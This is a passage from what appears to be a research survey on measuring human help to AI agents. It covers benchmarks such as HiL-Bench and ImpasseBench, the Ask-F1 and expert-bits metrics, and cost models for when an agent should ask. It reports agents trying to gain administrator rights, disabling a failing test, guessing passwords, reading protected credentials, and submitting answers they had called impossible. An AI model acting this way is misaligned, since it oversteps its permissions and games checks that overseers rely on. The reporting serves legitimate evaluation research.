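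The added cost matters more when the budget is tight. In the controlled KleverBench test, DeepSeek could spend at most $0.10 per run. It reached that limit in 23 of 31 runs with the kit excerpt, compared with 14 in each of the other conditions. Zhai and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 review its own solutions to 44 SWE-bench tasks. Reviews with a version of the kit took 39% longer than ordinary reviews and ended with 33 tasks solved, compared with 32 after ordinary reviews.

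Guidance can also save work. In Khatri's experiment, one project's instruction file included a warning that a test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. This comparison covers only five tasks and isn't statistically significant. In the first KleverBench comparison, agents with the kit needed about half as many turns as agents without it.

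Instruction files still take human work after the first draft. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies of thousands of projects in which developers frequently updated these files. Unlike a wrong hint, which affects one task, an outdated instruction affects every task until somebody corrects it.

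## Help given while the agent is working

In the experiments so far, the help was complete before the agent started work. Help can also arrive during a run, either because the agent asks for it or because a person watching steps in. An expert who writes a hint or a developer who volunteers a correction has already decided what the agent lacks, but an agent that gets help only on request has to work that out itself. It must notice that something is missing, judge that it can't find the information alone, and ask a question specific enough to get it, so it can fail by not asking even when it has all the programming skill the task requires.

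### Tasks with hidden gaps

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability separately from programming skill. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers questions by writing database queries. Annotators created three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One database question asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another requests figures for schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

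The answers to these blockers count as specification under the derivability test, because a blocker qualifies only if its answer appears nowhere in the agent's environment and the agent couldn't guess it. For example, annotators could not hide a limit of three retries, because an experienced developer would guess that number. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the answers and at least one model came close to 90% with all of them.

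Most blockers become apparent only during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it had access to the databases, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions without that access.

According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, agents ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`. A language model answers them, although the agents' instructions say that a knowledgeable person is available. The model returns the prepared answer if the question targets a blocker and the words "irrelevant question" if not. This makes the test repeatable, but a human colleague might work out what an agent meant by a vague question. The answering model also rejected about 9% of valid questions in a check against human judgments.

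### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of the blockers that those questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 10 questions on a task with five blockers. Four of the questions are relevant, and they resolve four blockers. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.53. If the agent needed 50 questions to resolve the same four blockers, precision would fall to 0.08 and Ask-F1 to 0.15. An ordinary average would fall only from 0.6 to 0.44, so it would do much less to discourage an agent from asking too many questions.

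Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed blocker fails the whole task and an unnecessary question may take someone only a minute to answer. If a task has five blockers, an agent that asks only three questions, each resolving a different blocker, scores 0.75 but fails, while an agent that resolves all five with 10 questions scores 0.67 and can pass. Ask-F1 therefore needs to appear beside the success rate.

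### Results when agents must ask

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs, first with all the answers supplied and then with the option to ask.

| Model | Tasks | All answers supplied | Must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
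| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 24% | 57% | 33% |

Every model lost at least 51 percentage points. Part of the drop comes from the design of the test, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has an independent 0.61 probability of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in 14% of runs and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly good at finding single blockers, and its 39.3% on the database tasks is close to that 36%.

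Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 60% of the blockers in the database tasks but only about 35% in the programming tasks. The two GPT models found few in either. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models miss many programming blockers because they have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern without recognizing it as a gap. A business rule in a database is more obviously something they can't infer.

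Newer models have improved on the programming tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15%. But GPT-5.5 solved only 27% of the database tasks, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. The published scores for these newer models don't include runs with all the answers supplied, so it is unknown how many of the remaining failures come from poor questions.

### Three patterns of failure

Trinh and colleagues had a model classify more than 3,600 failures and checked random samples by hand. They found a different pattern of failures in each model family.

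The GPT models acted confidently on wrong beliefs and asked only one or two questions per task on average. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column named `economic_resilience` to represent "stable economic conditions", even though it had been told in the supplied notes that the database had no such column. Access to `ask_human` hardly changed how these models failed, because they were rarely unsure enough to ask.

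Claude Opus 4.6 often expressed uncertainty but didn't act on it. In some database runs it wrote that the task was impossible and then submitted an answer. Trinh and colleagues report this in nine (45%) of the failures where the model pursued the wrong goal or made something up, but there were only 20 such failures.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad, imprecise questions. It averaged 6.6 per database task, and only about a third of them targeted a blocker.

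Trinh and colleagues consider these patterns stable properties of the models. The question counts fit that claim poorly. On the programming tasks, Claude asked the most questions and its questions were the least precise, while almost half of Gemini's were relevant.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for good behaviour. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a run, it also gained points equal to the fraction of the task's blockers it had found. On a task with four blockers, a useful question therefore added 0.55 points, so asking raised the expected reward whenever the chance of targeting a new blocker was above about 15%.

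After practising on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone.

The transfer supports them, but the same language model answered the questions in both kinds of task, so the transfer may be partly due to the trained model learning which phrasings the answering model accepts. Every training task also contained blockers, so asking something was always a good policy. The transfer therefore doesn't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking questions when its instructions are complete.

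### Barriers that an agent can see

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies obstacles that, unlike a missing requirement, produce an error message. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable repair tasks and disturbs the agent's environment in up to 12 ways. Some faults are persistent barriers, such as a source folder that only an administrator can unlock. Others prevent testing but still allow useful edits, and two disappear if the agent tries again.

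For every fault except these temporary ones, a program marks the step at which the agent has enough evidence to identify the fault. With a locked folder, the agent must first have an edit refused, then either check who owns the folder or try to change its permissions and be refused. An agent is over-persistent if it keeps trying after this point, even though only outside help can remove the barrier. Giving up before it has this evidence, or before it has retried a temporary fault, is a premature handoff.

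Chen and colleagues ran eight models with a budget of 80 steps, then repeated the runs with a tool called `escalate_to_human`, which ends the run and files a report asking for help. The table covers the persistent barriers.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued to the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
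| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Even without the tool, agents found the evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had established by step 5 that it could not edit a locked folder. But it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its budget ran out.

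Other unsafe requests included guessing passwords and reading protected credentials. All of those that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. This is partly because the evidence arrived early, with about 70 of the 80 steps still to come.

Agents without the tool could already stop honestly by submitting their work as unverified. The tool added an explicit option to ask for help and came with instructions to use it for persistent barriers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

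The benefit varied by model. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of runs against persistent barriers. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the scaffold for Qwen3-Coder. When the monitor detected a pattern such as a refused edit followed by a refused permission change, it reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On 102 other tasks, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the barrier after each accepted request, and the share of tasks the agent then solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

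Encouraging agents to ask for help also caused a few premature handoffs. Nine runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5 ended with no edits, even though the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts.

GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, rated 74.1% of 3,149 reports sufficient for someone to act on. Nearly all the reports named the barrier and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and tested. Terra rated its own reports highest, at 92.1% sufficient, which may reflect a preference for its own style even though it didn't know which model had written each report.

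### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the expected gain in success is worth more than the human time the question takes. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent first estimates how well it would do by acting now. It then estimates how well it would do after each possible answer and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the first estimate.

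Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the agent considers one of them 70% likely. If it picks the right meaning, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if it picks the wrong one, it fails. Asking the user which meaning is right raises the chance of success by 27 points, from 63% to 90%. If a success saves the user an hour, asking is worthwhile if it takes up to 16 minutes of the user's time. If the agent is already 98% sure of the meaning, asking adds 1.8 points and is worthwhile only if it takes up to about one minute.

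The calculation is only as good as the agent's estimates. An agent that is 98% sure and wrong will decide, quite correctly by its own numbers, not to interrupt anyone. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses this problem for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. Let *b* be the small model's chance of success and *q* the stronger model's. A wrong answer costs *L*, handing over costs *g*, and finishing the work alone costs *r*. The expected cost of finishing alone is *r* + (1 − *b*)*L*, and the expected cost of handing over is *g* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Handing over is cheaper when

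*b* < *q* − *g*/*L* + *r*/*L*

With *q* = 0.9, *g* = 0.15, *L* = 1 and no work left to do, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below 75%. The same formula applies to a human helper if *g* includes the helper's time.

The formula doesn't account for what the model could learn by working a little longer. In Shaikh's simulation, a model that followed it handed over 68% of its tasks, mostly at the first step. When the model used a rule that also counted the value of waiting, it handed over 40%, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.0%.

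Shaikh's evidence comes mainly from this simulation, which assumes how clearly a failing run differs from a successful one. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. A small test with real coding models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters confirmed two of three predictions. Better estimates of the chance of success therefore matter more than a cleverer rule, but the paper gives little evidence that agents can make such estimates on long tasks.

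### Searching or asking

Often an agent can also look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search its records, ask a person or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If they contain it with probability *p*, and each search would then find it with probability *α*, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

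*s*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, this chance falls from 30% at first to 4% after four failures and 2% after five.

An agent waiting for a reply should keep searching as long as *s*(*k*) × (*h* + *w*/*a*) is greater than the cost of a search, where *h* is the cost of the person's time to answer, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, and *a* is the chance that the person is available in any period. If *h* = *w* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and a search costs 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures. How soon it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person. In the same example, it should ask immediately if an interruption costs up to 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

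An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer, whereas searching takes time away from that work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of independent work raises the chance that the person has to answer a question under the optimal policy from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions is therefore not always a sign of a good agent.

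When several agents share one person, the order in which that person answers their questions matters too. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated from each task separately is always best. An urgent question can sometimes wait if its agent will probably find the answer alone, which leaves the person free for questions that only a human can answer. In simulated cases, their method for coordinating the agents reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

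All this assumes that the agent knows a requirement is missing and that the person's answer is correct. HiL-Bench shows that agents often don't know when a requirement is missing.

### Early and late answers

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much the timing of an answer matters. They removed one piece of information from each task, prevented the agent from asking for it, and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and require the agent to use various software tools.

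| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Goal, SWE-bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| Source of data, SWE-bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Rule or limit, SWE-bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, and that help after the midpoint is worse than none. That conclusion fits MCP-Atlas better than programming, since on SWE-bench Pro, information supplied at 90% of the expected run still added 12 to 25 points. These figures come from only 18 task versions and three models. Some tasks also needed just one action, so all five times for giving help fell at the same point, which makes late help look better than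 it is.

On their own, the models asked questions late or not at all. In 100 sessions per model on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) tested agents building new software to a client's requirements, comparing those that had to ask all their questions before coding with those that could keep asking throughout. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when all questions came first and seven only when questions could continue. With the other, the counts were 29 and three. Asking first may have worked better because new answers kept changing the agent's earlier decisions. A new project also has little existing code to explore, so more of the gaps are visible from the start. This may explain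 the apparent conflict with HiL-Bench, where agents had to start exploring before they could find most of the gaps.

### Developers who step in

Real users give much of their guidance without being asked. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to record their work with coding agents. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

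Some of these corrections add requirements that the original request left out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a "clarification spiral" in which the agent starts from a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains more, and a new misunderstanding follows.

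In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They intervened mostly because the agent was departing from the task's purpose or scope. Fewer had intervened because it was about to change a file it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

It is harder to find out whether an intervention helped. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) classifies the 29 interventions in one project. Ten clarified the task, and six corrected an agent that had gone off track. Nobody ran the same work without those six corrections, so we can't tell whether they rescued it, though they may have. Interruptions can also do harm. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that users often interrupted and ended the session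 before the agent had produced anything useful. This was one of the most common problems, although some of those users may have been right to stop a hopeless run. Nobody seems to have counted how often interventions rescue or derail runs in real development work. To do so, researchers would have to continue each run from the same point without the intervention and compare the results.

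## How to measure the amount of human help

Human help can be measured by its effect, meaning how much it raises the success rate, or by its size, in information, interventions or working time. Two agents may both succeed with help even though one needed only a file name and the other needed a page of instructions from someone who had already solved the task. More help often doesn't have a larger effect, since one sentence can make a failing run succeed and a day of supervision can change nothing.

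### Normalized gain

The hint gain counts every percentage point equally. A rise from 42% to 62% and a rise from 80% to 100% are both gains of 20 points, although the second removes every failure and the first removes only about a third of them. Normalized gain captures this difference by dividing the hint gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (assisted success rate − unaided success rate) / (1 − unaided success rate)

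In RExBench, localization hints raised the score of OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus from 42% to 62%, a normalized gain of 0.20/0.58, or 0.34. A rise from 80% to 100% would be a normalized gain of 1. The fraction of speedup recovered in the speedrun benchmark has the same form, with the next human record in place of a perfect score.

Normalizing the gain can change a comparison between agents. The same hints raised OpenHands' score by 14 points with o4-mini and by 10 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, but the normalized gain is about 0.15 for both because o4-mini started much lower and had more room to improve.

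The formula assumes that a 100% success rate is achievable. On two of the 12 RExBench tasks, no agent succeeded with any amount of help. If those two are impossible as written, the highest possible success rate is 83%, and the normalized gain for Claude 4.5 Opus is nearly 0.5 instead of 0.34.

Normalized gain is also unstable when the unaided success rate is high. An agent that succeeds in 57 of 60 runs without hints and 58 with them has a normalized gain of 0.33, almost the same as Claude 4.5 Opus, which succeeded in 12 more runs with hints than without. When hints lower the success rate, a fall from 95% to 90% gives a gain of −1, while a fall from 23% to 13%, which is twice as large, gives −0.13. The gain is undefined for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Othello task, because its unaided rate was 100% and the formula divides by zero. Normalized gain is therefore useful only when reported with the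 two success rates and the number of runs.

### The least help that reaches a target

An evaluator can fix the success rate and look for the least help that reaches it, instead of fixing the help and measuring success. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose this method, which they call an assisted evaluation. A standby user, either a person or another AI agent, helps the agent and records every involvement. The amount of help depends on which of five roles the user plays.

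| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L5 | Observer | Watches the activity log and can only switch the agent off |
| L4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions, supplies passwords and helps when the agent is stuck |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives expertise, preferences and feedback, but can't edit the agent's work directly |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans with the agent, does some of the tasks and can take over at any point |
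| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions, calling on the agent for single steps |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the roles with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At L4, the agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. At L3, it might ask what the report needs to do. At L2, it tells the user that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides whether to get access or skip it. At L1, the user searches the web while the agent suggests search terms.

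The evaluation has three steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as success in 80% of runs, and runs the agent on the benchmark with no user involvement. If the agent reaches the threshold on every main task, it is an L5 agent.
2. If it doesn't, the evaluator repeats the tasks with an approver. If the agent still falls short, the user also acts as a consultant in the next round, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold.
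3. The evaluator reads the records from the successful round and assigns the level that best matches what the user did.

An agent that needs an operator goes through all five rounds. On a benchmark the size of RExBench, with 12 tasks and five runs of each per round, that means 300 runs, 240 of which require a user to be available. To save work, Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to end up, then giving less help if it succeeds and more if it fails. Starting at L3 limits the evaluation to three rounds for any agent, but an agent that can do everything alone then needs all three, instead of the one it would need if the evaluation started at L5.

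The threshold is stricter than it looks, because the agent must reach it on every task. Suppose an agent's true success rate is exactly 80% on each of 12 tasks, and the evaluator runs each task five times. The agent has a 74% chance of succeeding at least four times on a given task, but only about a 3% chance of doing so on all 12. The evaluator would almost certainly assign it a lower level of autonomy than its true success rate warrants. Running each task more times or averaging over the tasks would reduce this problem.

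The procedure also assumes that more help never lowers the success rate, which isn't true for the Othello task. The helper's experience can also affect the results. A person who has watched an agent fail the same task in three rounds will give better advice in the fourth, so each round needs a new helper. At L1, a competent user can do most of the task themselves, and success is then weak evidence of the agent's ability.

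A single level may not describe a whole project. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) proposes five levels for research in mathematics and machine learning, from no AI involvement to fully autonomous research loops, and notes that a researcher might use different levels for different tasks in the same project. A claim that an agent worked "at the consultant level" could also mean nearly opposite things, depending on whose labels are used. In *The Agentic Researcher*, the AI is the consultant and gives targeted assistance while the researcher does the core intellectual work, whereas for Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the human is the consultant and the agent does most of the work.

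Levels can also mark the point where an agent can't continue without a person. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades chemistry agents by the outermost feedback loop they can close without mandatory human intervention. The scale runs from fixed workflows (L1) through computational work (L2) and physical experiments (L3) to setting a scientific agenda (L4). It shows which part of the work needs people, but not how much they do there. An agent that needs a chemist before every experiment would presumably stay at L2 whether the chemist only presses a button or redesigns the experiment.

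### Information supplied

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* measures help in "expert bits", the amount of information a human expert has to supply for the agent to succeed. An expert who picks one of *N* equally likely options supplies log₂ *N* bits, so picking one of two supplies 1 bit and picking one of 64 supplies 6. If the options aren't equally likely, the choice supplies −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the agent would have made the same choice alone.

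Bits from successive choices add up. Suppose an agent proposes four equally likely next steps at each of ten points in a task, and an expert picks the right one each time. Each choice supplies 2 bits, so the expert supplies 20 bits in total. An agent choosing at random would have about a one in a million (2⁻²⁰) chance of getting all ten right.

This conversion makes the measure useful for tasks that an agent never completes alone. An agent that needs 8 bits would succeed about once in 256 runs, and one that needs 20 bits about once in a million. A benchmark with 60 runs would probably report 0% for both, but their expert bits would show that the first is much closer to success. The conversion assumes that only the expert's route works. If other routes would also work, the agent's real chance of success is higher than the bits suggest.

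The number of bits depends on both the hint and the agent. If a project has 64 files and the agent has no idea which one to edit, naming the file supplies 6 bits. If the agent already gives that file a probability of 75%, naming it supplies only 0.4 bits. The number also doesn't measure the expert's effort, since someone who spends a day deciding which of two equally plausible proofs is correct still supplies only one bit.

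Most hints are free text, and nobody can list all the sentences that the expert might have written. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, avoid this problem by measuring how far the human input changes the probability of the model's output. If *x* is the human input and *y* is the output, the human contribution is

*φ* = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) / *I*(*y*)

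Here *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*) measures how surprising the output is without the input, and *I*(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*) measures the same with the input. If a text has 400 bits of surprise without the person's outline and 300 with it, the outline accounts for 100 of the 400 bits, so *φ* is 0.25.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models polish a complete text or write one from a summary, a title or a subject. As expected, the measured human contribution fell as the person supplied less. The measure agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts, but the test left out the hardest cases, pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less.

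The measure would be less reliable for code, because it counts any gain in predictability as a contribution, even when the predicted part doesn't matter. A formatting rule could count as a large contribution because it makes hundreds of words and symbols in a program more predictable, while a hint that corrects a minus sign could count as a small one even if it decides whether the experiment works. Xie and colleagues did not test the measure on agents, whose output also depends on search results and error messages from their tools. An evaluator also needs the model's output probabilities, which companies don't always make available.

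### Why a derivable hint can be worth a lot

By a strict information-theoretic measure, most hints provide zero bits of information. For example, the files in RExBench already determine the special token's ID, so a perfect reasoner would give the correct ID a probability of 1 before reading the hint, and −log₂ 1 = 0. The same is true of anything that counts as a hint under the derivability test.

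Facts that can be derived may still take a great deal of computation to derive. The product of two prime numbers determines both primes, but if they are large enough, no known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Someone who reveals one of them adds no information in the strict sense, but saves all of that computation.

Expert bits avoid the zero by using the agent's own probabilities, which reflect what it has worked out so far, so the measure depends on when the expert steps in. An agent that has just opened a project may give the right file a probability of 1 in 64, which makes a hint naming that file worth 6 bits. After ten minutes of searching, the agent may have raised the probability to 9 in 10, and the same hint is then worth only about 0.15 bits. An evaluator who reports bits therefore also needs to report how much searching the agent had done before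 the hint.

It also makes sense to measure specification and hints separately. If an instruction leaves out a setting with eight equally plausible values, stating the value supplies 3 bits that the agent could not have found by searching. A hint is better measured by the work it saves, such as the steps or computing time the agent would have needed to find the same fact.

### Interventions and expert time

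The simplest way to measure help given during a run is to count it. An intervention rate divides the number of human interventions by the number of consequential decisions in the run. A decision is consequential if a mistake would change the result or waste a lot of resources, as when an error in a chemistry agent's text leads to an expensive simulation. Suppose an agent's attempt to repeat a published study involves 20 such decisions, including which dataset to use, which baseline to compare with and which failed runs to exclude. If a researcher makes or overrules four of them, the rate is 0.2. Dividing by decisions rather than tool calls prevents an agent from looking more independent just because it runs many trivial commands.

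However, the rate depends on what the evaluator counts as a decision. If another evaluator divides the same run into 40 decisions, the rate falls to 0.1. The rate also gives every intervention equal weight, so renaming an output file counts as much as suggesting the central idea of a proof. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that approvers may lose interest and approve actions without thinking. An approval that was 98% certain in advance supplies 0.03 bits of information, but it still counts as an intervention.

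A low rate can also mean that nobody was paying attention. When an agent's program runs normally and produces plausible but wrong numbers, as often happened in RExBench, a supervisor has no obvious reason to step in. An agent that rarely asks questions will also have a low rate, whether or not it needed help. HiL-Bench therefore scores the agent's questions with Ask-F1 instead of only counting them.

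People also intervene more when more is at stake. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. It excluded Anthropic's coding agents, so the figures describe ordinary chatbot use. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for tasks with no lasting consequences and 12.4 for high-stakes tasks. The extra turns may reflect harder tasks, but users also wrote more specific requests and copied the output unchanged less often, so greater care probably explains at least some of the increase.

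Shao and colleagues also used a language model to rate who led each conversation on a five-point Human Agency Scale, which runs from the AI acting alone (H1) to complete human control (H5). In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted (H4). The researchers checked the model's labels against their own on ten conversations for each property in the study, and at first only 56% matched. They then rewrote the model's instructions until all the labels on those conversations matched. Because the instructions were adjusted to fit those examples, the perfect match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on the rest of the data. Anyone who counts interventions automatically needs a separate set of examples to check the counts.

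Expert time is easier to compare with the value of the result. It should include the time spent writing instructions and hints, watching the agent, answering questions and checking the output. For hints, a simple calculation shows when the time is well spent. Suppose the expert needs *T* hours to do the task alone, *W* hours to write a hint and *V* hours to check the agent's result, and does the task personally if the agent fails. With an unaided success rate of *u* and an assisted success rate of *a*, the expected time is

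without the hint: *V* + (1 − *u*)*T*

with the hint: *W* + *V* + (1 − *a*)*T*

The hint saves time only if writing it takes less than the hint gain multiplied by the time the task would take, or *W* < (*a* − *u*)*T*. For a ten-hour task and a gain of 20 points, the limit is two hours. Using the agent without a hint saves time only if checking its result takes less than the unaided success rate multiplied by the task time, or *V* < *uT*. With an unaided success rate of 42%, checking the result of a ten-hour task must take less than 4.2 hours.

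Someone has to solve a task before a hint can be based on its gold solution, so the hint can't save time on that task. Such a hint is useful for measuring the agent, but the improvement it produces doesn't show how much an expert who hasn't solved the task could help with a quick suggestion.

Measuring help in minutes also has a weakness, because a minute of one person's help can be much more useful than a minute of another's. A specialist may take seconds to write a sentence that draws on years of experience, while a student might need a week to reach the same idea. A time count therefore needs to account for the helper's expertise.

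### Help compared with repeated attempts

An evaluator can often raise the success rate without any hint by running the agent again. An agent with a 20% chance per run has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent runs (its pass@5) and an 89% chance in ten.

This suggests another way to express the value of a hint, as the number of unaided attempts that would achieve the same result:

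*k* = ln(1 − *a*) / ln(1 − *u*)

For a rise from 42% to 62%, *k* is about 1.8, so two unaided runs would do slightly better than one run with the hint. For a rise from 8% to 22%, *k* is about three. If the unaided rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

The formula works for a single task, but applying it to an agent's average success rate on a benchmark can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. If an agent has a 42% chance of solving each task, a second attempt raises the rate to 66%. If it always solves 42% of the tasks and never solves the others, a second attempt adds nothing, and only help can raise the rate. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes, so an evaluator should calculate the effect of extra attempts for each task and then average the results.

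Repeated attempts are useful only if someone or something can recognise the successful one. If each run succeeds 20% of the time, picking one of five results at random also succeeds 20% of the time. Even an imperfect check helps a lot. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first accepted result from up to five runs. The user then gets a correct result 58% of the time, a wrong one 23% of the time and nothing 19% of the time. More runs can't raise the success rate above 71%, because 29% of accepted results are wrong.

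Benchmarks use hidden tests or a gold solution to identify the successful run. A researcher who doesn't know the answer has no such check, so a pass@5 score can greatly overstate how useful five attempts would be in practice. If an expert chooses the best of five results, that choice is also human help and supplies up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

First Proof, a mathematics challenge from February 2026, shows how much this selection can matter. It consists of ten research-level problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for mathematics, twice on all ten. They gave it the unaltered problem statements and no other guidance. According to a majority of the experts who judged the proofs, one run solved four problems and the other five,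 and taking the better attempt at each problem gives six.

The score of six depends on experts distinguishing a sound proof from a faulty one on three problems. On one of these, only five of seven experts considered the better proof correct. The two runs also used different underlying models, so they weren't true repeats of a single agent. Someone who used Aletheia once could have expected it to solve four or five problems.

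Checking can take longer than the agent's own work. In December 2025, the same team ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The runs took about a week and returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians took until December 21 to narrow these down for specialists, who then examined the remaining ones closely. Of the 200 solutions they could clearly judge, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant, so people judged about 15 solutions for each one that did. Most of the other 50 correct solutions relied on a reading that made the problem trivial.

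An agent that admits failure reduces the human work of checking solutions. Aletheia uses a separate component to check proposed solutions, and it returned no solution in either run on four of the First Proof problems. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions and was right on more than 82% of those it answered. Feng, Trinh and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in exchange for greater accuracy, since experts have limited time for checking. Counting only solved problems gives an agent no credit for admitting failure.

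### What an evaluation should disclose

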